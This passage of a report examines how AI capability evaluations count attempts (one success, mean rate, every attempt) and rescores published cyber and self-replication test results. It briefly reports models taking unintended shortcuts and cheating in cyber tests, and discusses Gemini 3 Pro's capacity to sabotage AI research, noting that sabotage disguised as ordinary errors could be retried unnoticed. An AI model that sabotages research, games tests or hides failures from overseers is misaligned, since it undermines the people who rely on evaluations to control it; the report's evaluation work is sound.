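| 50 tasks, 1 attempt each | 7.1 |

Unlimited attempts at the five tasks would still leave a standard error of 12.9 points.

Measurements on real agents support spreading attempts over more tasks. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, divides its tasks into "worlds" from several domains. For a single agent, 53% of the variance in outcomes came from the difficulty of the domain and the world, which repeated attempts can't reduce. Three attempts at each of 27 worlds gave 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance of one attempt at each of 80.

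Repetition matters more when an evaluator compares versions of an agent on a few fixed tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran each of its 432 test conditions five times and found that about 54% of the variance in scores was noise between runs, while the rest came from the agent's configuration. If that ratio holds, averaging five runs reduces noise to about 19% of the variance in the averaged scores.

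The right balance also depends on what the score is meant to represent. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish a model's true average on a fixed list of tasks from its average on the wider range of tasks the list represents. More attempts can make the estimate of the first as precise as the evaluator likes. For the five tasks in the example above, ten attempts each give a standard error of 5.8 points if only those tasks matter, and 14.1 points if they stand for a broader ability. A capability threshold normally concerns the broader ability, even if the developer writes its rule for a fixed list.

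Treating every attempt as a separate task hides this difference. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, that mistake shrank the standard error from 7.3 points to 2.5 without changing the average. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that conventional analyses often overlook that attempts are grouped within tasks and tasks within subjects, which can make evaluators overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities.

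Extra attempts are still worthwhile when an evaluator wants to know the success rate on each task or whether the model ever succeeds at a particularly dangerous one.

### Ten attempts in an international test

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how many attempts government institutes needed when testing AI models. For the cybersecurity part, teams from Britain, the European Union and Australia tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. The teams ran ten attempts per task.

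Uncertainty in the average success rate decreased over the first five attempts, but running ten did not reduce it significantly further, as the variance formula predicts. The standard error due to differences between attempts is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, *K*, so five attempts remove 55% of the single-attempt error and ten remove 68%. More attempts don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

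However, five attempts are enough only to estimate the average. Five more help an evaluator looking for a rare success, because a task with a 5% success rate has a 23% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 40% chance in ten.

Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks (49%), and Model F did so on 45 (57%). The one-success count was therefore 49 percentage points higher than the strict count for Model E and 57 points higher for Model F. In a separate run at a higher temperature, their average success rates were 67.5% and 56.5%. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k.

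Changing the prompt or removing one of the tools had no significant effect on success in the statistical model, while the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. On Cybench, Model E ran out of its allowance of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of failed attempts, but doubling the allowance barely helped.

Some failures may have come from the test environment rather than the models. An automated scan of the Intercode transcripts flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 harder tasks but in very few of the easier ones.

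### Testing a long task in stages

When a task has many steps, a model may fail every attempt that evaluators can practically run. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes two ways to estimate the model's success rate anyway. One is the **milestone method**, in which evaluators divide the task into ordered stages, start the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and multiply the stages' success rates.

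Suppose a task has two stages, each with a 10% success rate, so the whole task has a 1% success rate. Out of 100 full attempts, about 90 fail at the first stage, so only about ten provide information about the second. Testing each stage separately 100 times gives an estimate of the overall success rate with a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. Using the same 200 stage attempts for full attempts allows about 182 of them, and the standard error is 0.74 points.

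The second proposal, **expert best-of-N**, is for stages the model can't complete alone. At each step the model suggests several actions, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model gave each one. A human expert then chooses the first one likely to make progress. Choosing the action ranked *i* multiplies the estimated success probability by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the top suggestion and 1/6 for the second.

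Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* and found that each reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces bias. The milestone method underestimated success rates on many realistic tasks. This can happen when a model completes the stages in a different order, skips one or reaches the goal by a route the evaluators didn't foresee.

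Expert best-of-N underestimated success on all the tasks, and more severely. Højmark and colleagues blame the factor used to adjust for the expert's help. Even if the model's top suggestion is right at all 20 steps of a task, the formula gives an estimate of (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

These biases are dangerous in a safety test because they push the estimate down. An unbiased but noisy test sometimes raises a false alarm and sometimes misses a danger, but a precise test that is biased downwards can miss the danger every time. A developer could check a milestone estimate by running full attempts on easier versions of the task, where complete successes are common enough to count.

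### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Phuong and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models a task called "Implement paper", which had four milestones. Both models failed all ten unaided attempts at each milestone. The researchers reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task in a single trial. That bound doesn't give the chance of success over a long series of attempts.

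Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how many attempts a model could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer depends on how much progress a failure erases:

| What happens after a failure | Attempts for which the record keeps risk below 1% |
|---|---|
| The model returns to the start | 169, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof |
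| The model keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

Each attempt here is one try at one milestone. The limit is 166 when counted in complete trials, each of which runs from the start until the first failure or the final success.

The figure of 169 takes three steps to derive:

1. A set of success probabilities is plausible if it gives at least a 2.5% chance of 40 failures in 40 attempts. The most dangerous plausible case has the same probability at all four milestones, so (1 − *p*)^40 = 0.025, which gives *p* = 8.8%. A single milestone could have a higher probability, but the others would then have to be lower, and the product would be smaller.
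2. A model that loses all its progress after a failure must succeed four times in a row. The chance of this on any particular four attempts is at most 0.088^4, or about 0.006%.
3. In *B* attempts, a run of four successes can end at *B* − 3 different points, so the total risk is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.006%. It stays below 1% up to *B* = 169.

Step 3 slightly overstates the risk because it adds the chances for every possible end point as if a run could start at any attempt. The computer-assisted proof calculates the risk more exactly and raises the limit to 185.

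If the model keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere in the series. With *p* at 8.8%, the chance of this passes 1% on the 11th attempt and reaches about 98% after 100. Given the same forty failures, the risk over 100 attempts is therefore below 0.6% if the model does not keep its progress, but success could be nearly certain if it does.

An offline search for software flaws is closer to the second situation because the model can save its files, while an intrusion into a monitored network is closer to the first. Evaluators who use the milestone method should therefore state the consequences of a failure in the situation they fear.

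The difference also determines how much testing a developer needs. For a task with four milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the evidence needed to keep the risk below 0.01% over a million attempts. About 1,200 failures without a success are enough if each failure erases all progress, but about 16 million are needed if progress is kept. The required number grows with the fourth root of *B* in the first case and in proportion to *B* in the second. Tasks with checkpoints that save some progress fall in between.

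These guarantees rest on strong assumptions:

- The model must pass every milestone in order, with no other route to the goal.
- Attempts in the test must be independent, with their number fixed in advance.
- In real use, the model's chance at a milestone must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the series. This excludes learning from mistakes and better help from the user.

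The last assumption is the hardest to defend, and the test can't check it. A state that evaluators prepare may be harder to continue from than one the model reaches by its own method. Højmark and colleagues found that milestone estimates are often too low, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. A hidden cause shared by all the attempts would also break it. If such a cause let the model pass two milestones 8.8% of the time and fail both otherwise, the calculation for independent attempts would give only a 0.8% chance of passing both.

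Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present the result of 169 attempts as a conditional calculation, and it is best read that way. The much lower figure of ten is more informative for a developer because it shows how little forty failures can guarantee, even when all the other assumptions are true.

### Forecasting rare events at the scale of real use

A public model may answer billions of requests a day, far more than any developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk of harmful answers at that scale from the few test requests that came closest to producing one. They call the chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour its "elicitation probability". A request that produces no harmful answer in one test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, and an evaluator learns more from that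 probability than from the single result.

The method uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The researchers measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test request and convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest requests, the scores often follow a straight line:

ln(share of requests with a score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

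They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line to predict the riskiest request in a much larger set. Under this pattern, −ln *p* for the riskiest request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the probability is 0.1% for the riskiest request in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000. It should then be about 4.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 13% for the riskiest in 100,000.

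Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, that figure rose to 86%.

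The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed that scores follow a bell curve. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. This is hard to reconcile with the 72% unless a minority of forecasts were wrong by much more.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. But a dangerous answer can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

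The forecasts could also reveal a high combined risk when no single request is very risky. If *n* users each send one request, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*ᵢ is the chance that request *i* gets a harmful answer. For a million requests with a one-in-a-million chance each, this is 63%. When Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 requests, their average error was 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

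The larger set of requests was at most about a thousand times the size of the test set, and both came from the same source. Forecasts for billions of requests would have to extrapolate much further. Attackers also adapt their requests when they fail, and the experiments did not cover this, so the forecasts apply better to ordinary use than to determined attackers.

Applying the method to long hacking or research tasks would be difficult. An evaluator can't calculate an agent's chance of success from token probabilities, because the agent can succeed in many ways and its tools respond differently in each. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the chance by sampling, since even one success gives a rate of 10%. Jones and colleagues suggest ending sampling early for cases that are unlikely to be among the riskiest and using the remaining attempts on the others, which would help here. An evaluator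 with a fixed budget could run a few attempts at every task, then hundreds at those where the model came closest to succeeding.

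## How published results fare under each rule

Google applied all three ways of counting to one model in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In the hacking tests, it made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and recorded a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. In the biology tests it used average scores, and in a test of sabotage it treated the model's unreliability as reassuring.

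### Google's counts for Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older set of hacking tests, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. On two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges the intended way, and counted both as solved. In July 2026, UK AISI also reported cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations.

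Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 is hard to interpret because the number of attempts ranged from 10 to 200. A challenge with a 1% success rate has a 10% chance of counting as solved after 10 attempts and an 87% chance after 200. If Gemini 3 Pro succeeded once in 200 attempts on each of the eleven solved challenges, its mean success rate over all 12 would be about 0.5%. If it succeeded on every attempt at those eleven, the mean would be 92%. Readers can't tell where the mean falls between these figures without the number of successes on each challenge.

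Google wants the tests to show how much the model would reduce an attacker's costs on average. At the same price per attempt, a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts costs 200 times as much per success as one that always succeeds. The published count is therefore useful as a warning, but it reveals little about how much money an attacker would save.

For multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, Google shuffled the answer options, asked each question several times and reported the overall share of correct answers. This mean success rate suits a test of knowledge that Google considers necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

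Outside testers also examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. They found that it was better at this than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. Google's experts agreed that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, partly because it could not yet carry out such sabotage reliably. This reasoning works if a failed attempt would alert staff, but it is weaker if failures look like ordinary programming mistakes, because the model could then try again.

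### Anthropic's rules after 2023

Anthropic continued to use its one-in-ten rule on five tasks and, in a later evaluation report, called it a "yellow line".

A yellow line should warn the developer before a model reaches the real threshold, the red line. The original policy set the red line at a 50% success rate on tasks of this kind, so both lines required the model to pass half the tasks. If Anthropic had picked its five tasks at random, a model that could pass exactly half of all suitable tasks would pass two or fewer of the five, and so miss the yellow line, 50% of the time. A model that could pass 60% would miss it 32% of the time. Any safety margin therefore has to come from accepting one success in ten attempts as a pass.

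Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, describes its capability thresholds in words. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research sets numbers for cost and the speed of AI progress, but not for success rate. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also meets the threshold if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years at the earlier pace, so if "effective"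 computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a doubled year.

The cost limit implies a minimum success rate for a single task. If an attempt costs *c* and a human would charge *H* for the same work, the expected cost per success stays within the limit of 5*H* when the success rate *p* is at least *c*/(5*H*).

| Cost of one attempt | Lowest success rate within the limit |
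|---|---|
| Same as a human | 20% |
| One tenth of the human cost | 2% |
| One hundredth of the human cost | 0.2% |

In 2023, Anthropic allowed an attempt to cost as much as an expert. At that price, a model that succeeded once in ten attempts would pass the old test but exceed the new cost limit. If each attempt cost a tenth as much, the new limit would be more lenient than the old rule. These figures leave out the cost of checking the results. To replace the whole staff, the model would also have to do every kind of task they do.

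### OpenAI's tests and its outside evaluators

OpenAI has also used one-success counts for hacking, with 12 attempts per exercise in its 2025 tests.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard challenges in one suite and 7 of 11 long attack scenarios in another. It solved 19 of 197 challenges (just under 10%) in FrontierCyber, a suite that uses real software and hardware without planted flaws.

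GPT-5.6 Sol would fall short of half the FrontierCyber challenges under any rule, because the mean success rate can't be higher than the share of tasks solved at least once. Irregular nevertheless concluded that the model had abilities relevant to misuse, including finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in several real systems. An attacker needs only one such flaw in a widely used program, so a pass mark of half the suite would be too high for this threat, however the evaluator counted attempts.

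According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges and exploited several previously unknown flaws that the older model had not identified. It still did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges.

The developers' rules differ in what they count as well as in how many attempts they allow:

| Developer and date | What it tested | Rule |
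|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023, and its later yellow line | Early signs of autonomous replication | At least one success in 10 attempts on half of five tasks |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Hacking exercises | At least one success in 12 attempts |
| Google, November 2025 | Hacking challenges | At least one success in 10 to 200 attempts |
| Google, November 2025 | Biology and chemistry questions | Share of all answers that were correct |
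| Google, November 2025 | AI research tasks | Best score in 16 attempts, with one exception |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated AI research | Cost of replacing staff, or a doubled rate of progress |

### Rescoring the 32-step network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has access needs 32 steps to take over the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI publishes how many attempts succeeded, so readers can apply any of the rules.

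In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best models tested earlier had succeeded in 6 and 7.

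All of these models count as able to complete the attack if one success is enough, and none do if every attempt must succeed. A rule based on the mean distinguishes between them. If the threshold is success in half the attempts, Mythos Preview missed it in April and met it in May.

That change could easily be due to chance. The two versions had nine successes between them in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. A model with a constant success rate of 45%, the average of the two versions, would succeed in at least five of ten attempts about half the time, so its verdict would depend largely on chance.

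Other evidence suggests that the newer version was better. It completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the April version had never completed it. But ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on the first network. An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so the 84 attempts would cost about $7,100 at that price.

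Larger differences are easier to establish. If Kimi K3 and the model with seven successes were equally capable, a gap at least as large as theirs would occur only 2% of the time.

### What the institutes concluded from these results

After three successes in ten attempts, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. CAISI and AISI reached almost the same conclusion about Kimi K3 after one success in ten. In effect, the institutes used the one-success rule to decide whether a model could carry out the attack, which is reasonable for a network without defenders.

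Requiring only one success is a poor way to rank models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed one attempt. In AISI's April results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished. Under the one-success rule, Kimi K3 passes and Claude Opus 4.6 fails because of a single attempt. If both models had a true success rate of 10% and made ten attempts each, there would be a 45% chance that one succeeded at least once and the other never did.

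The institutes compared models mainly by the average number of steps they completed. This average counts progress in unfinished attempts, but it can't replace the success rate in a threshold. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps, so it would meet a threshold of half the steps without ever taking over the network. An attacker who wants to steal data may not need the whole network. For that threat, the evaluator should count how often the model reaches the relevant step.

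AISI uses different counts for its shorter hacking tasks:

- To compare open and closed models, AISI averaged success over five attempts at each of 70 tasks. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI simply tried again until it cooperated.
- To measure time horizons, AISI used an 80% success rate, where METR usually uses 50%.
- To compare costs, it used only tasks that both models in the comparison had completed on every attempt. On those tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2, an open model, cost $6.12.

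The cost comparison leaves out tasks on which either model sometimes failed. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts on those tasks, so the difference in cost per success there could be larger or smaller than the published one.

### A harder network that removes the disagreement

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

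Under all three rules, both Astra models have the ability and GPT-5.6 Sol lacks it. The only question is how to count the attempt interrupted by a fault in the testing equipment. If the evaluator counted it as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's mean would drop to 92%, and the fault alone would make the model fail a rule that required 12 successes in 12 attempts.

Twelve successes in a row put the one-sided 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this test at 78%. Each success was also fairly cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

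However, a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The 23 successes therefore show that the models can take over this network from a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network in the next version.

The test network had automatic protection on individual machines, but no security team or AI system responding to incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given real defenders time to interrupt an attempt that succeeded in the test. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

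Anews reports that the researchers say the results support the conclusion that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Changing the counting rule would not affect this evidence, so a critic would have to argue that the network was too unlike a real one.

### Rescoring tests of autonomy

RepliBench, which UK AISI published in 2025, tests for early signs that a model could copy itself without human help. It reported pass@10, which can't be converted into a mean or a strict count without the results for each task.

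Suppose a model has a pass@10 of 50% on a group of tasks. Two extreme cases give the limits on its mean success rate:

- If every task has the same success probability, that probability is 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or 6.7%. This is the lowest possible mean, because a given mean produces the highest pass@10 when all tasks are equally hard.
- If the model always completes half the tasks and never completes the others, the mean is 50%. This is the highest possible mean, because no task's success probability can exceed its pass@10.

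The share of tasks completed in all ten attempts would be practically zero in the first case and 50% in the second. A model can have a pass@10 of 95% with a mean success rate of only 26%. A RepliBench score therefore can't be compared directly with METR's results for autonomous work, which are based on mean success rates.

Google's test of AI research uses a similar count for tasks with graded scores. The company chose five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that take human engineers several hours, and ran Gemini 3 Pro on each task 24 times, with two hours per attempt. It then estimated the best score the model would get in 16 attempts, which total 32 hours.

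Google made an exception for one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, and used the average. The model can't see its own score in that task, so it would have no way to choose its best attempt.

The estimate of the best score may be slightly too low. Google bootstrapped the attempts, meaning it drew repeated random samples of 16 from the 24. An ordinary bootstrap puts each attempt back after drawing it, so about half of the samples would leave out the best attempt. If each sample contained 16 different attempts, only a third would leave it out.

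Gemini 3 Pro's combined score was well below Google's alert threshold. An average over attempts can't exceed the best score, so switching to the mean would not have changed that result. Changing the rule is more likely to matter when a model passes a threshold under the most lenient count.

### The results side by side

The table applies each rule to the published results. A suite of tasks meets the half-success threshold if half the tasks are completed under the rule in question. A network is a single task, so it meets the threshold with one success under the lenient rule, success in half the attempts under the mean, and success in every attempt under the strict rule. "Unknown" marks results that can't be rescored because the successes on each task are missing.

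| Test and model | Published count | At least one success | Mean success rate | Success every time | Half-success threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Yes | 30% | No | Only with one success |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | Yes | 60% | No | With one success or the mean |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Yes | 30% | No | Only with one success |
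| The Last Ones, Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1 of 10 attempts | Yes | 10% | No | Only with one success |
| Cooling Tower, newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Yes | 30% | No | Only with one success |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 attempts | Yes | 100% | Yes | Under every rule |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed attempts | Yes | 100% | Yes | Under every rule |
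| Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | No successes | No | 0% | No | Under no rule |
| Google's older hard challenges, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 of 12 solved at least once | 92% | Unknown, about 0.5% to 92% | Unknown, 0% to 92% | With one success; otherwise unknown |
| Google's newer challenges, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 0 of 13 solved | 0% | 0% | 0% | Under no rule |
| FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 197 solved at least once | 10% | Unknown, at most 10% | Unknown, at most 10% | Under no rule |
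| Long attack scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 solved at least once | 64% | Unknown, at most 64% | Unknown, at most 64% | With one success; otherwise unknown |
| RepliBench, example of a 50% score | pass@10 | 50% | Unknown, 6.7% to 50% | Unknown, 0% to 50% | With one success; otherwise only in the extreme case |

### Why a different count may not change the decision

Developers can use judgment when interpreting a test score. Google's experts review the results before the company decides whether a model has reached a critical level. The company adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and if it can't rule out that a model has reached the level, it applies safeguards accordingly.

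Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for hacking because it solved 11 of the 12 older challenges at least once. It completed none of the 13 newer challenges, each of which simulated a complete attack with several stages. After reviewing the evidence, Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but kept its safeguards against hacking as a precaution.

A stricter count might have left the model below the alert threshold, depending on how often it solved the 11 challenges. The judgement about the critical level would probably not have changed, because the model scored zero on the newer challenges under every rule.

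In biology, Google kept its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro even though the model did not reach the alert threshold. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached that threshold, and Google could not at first rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Further analysis convinced the company that it had not. Google then revised its framework to focus more directly on expected harm, and assessed Gemini 3 Pro under the new version.

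The counting rule still matters despite this precaution, because a stricter count could delay the closer examination that follows an alert. A record of successes and failures is also much easier for outsiders to check than an expert's judgement. If Google published the number of attempts and successes on each of the 12 older challenges, other researchers could work out whether the model would have met the alert threshold under a different rule.
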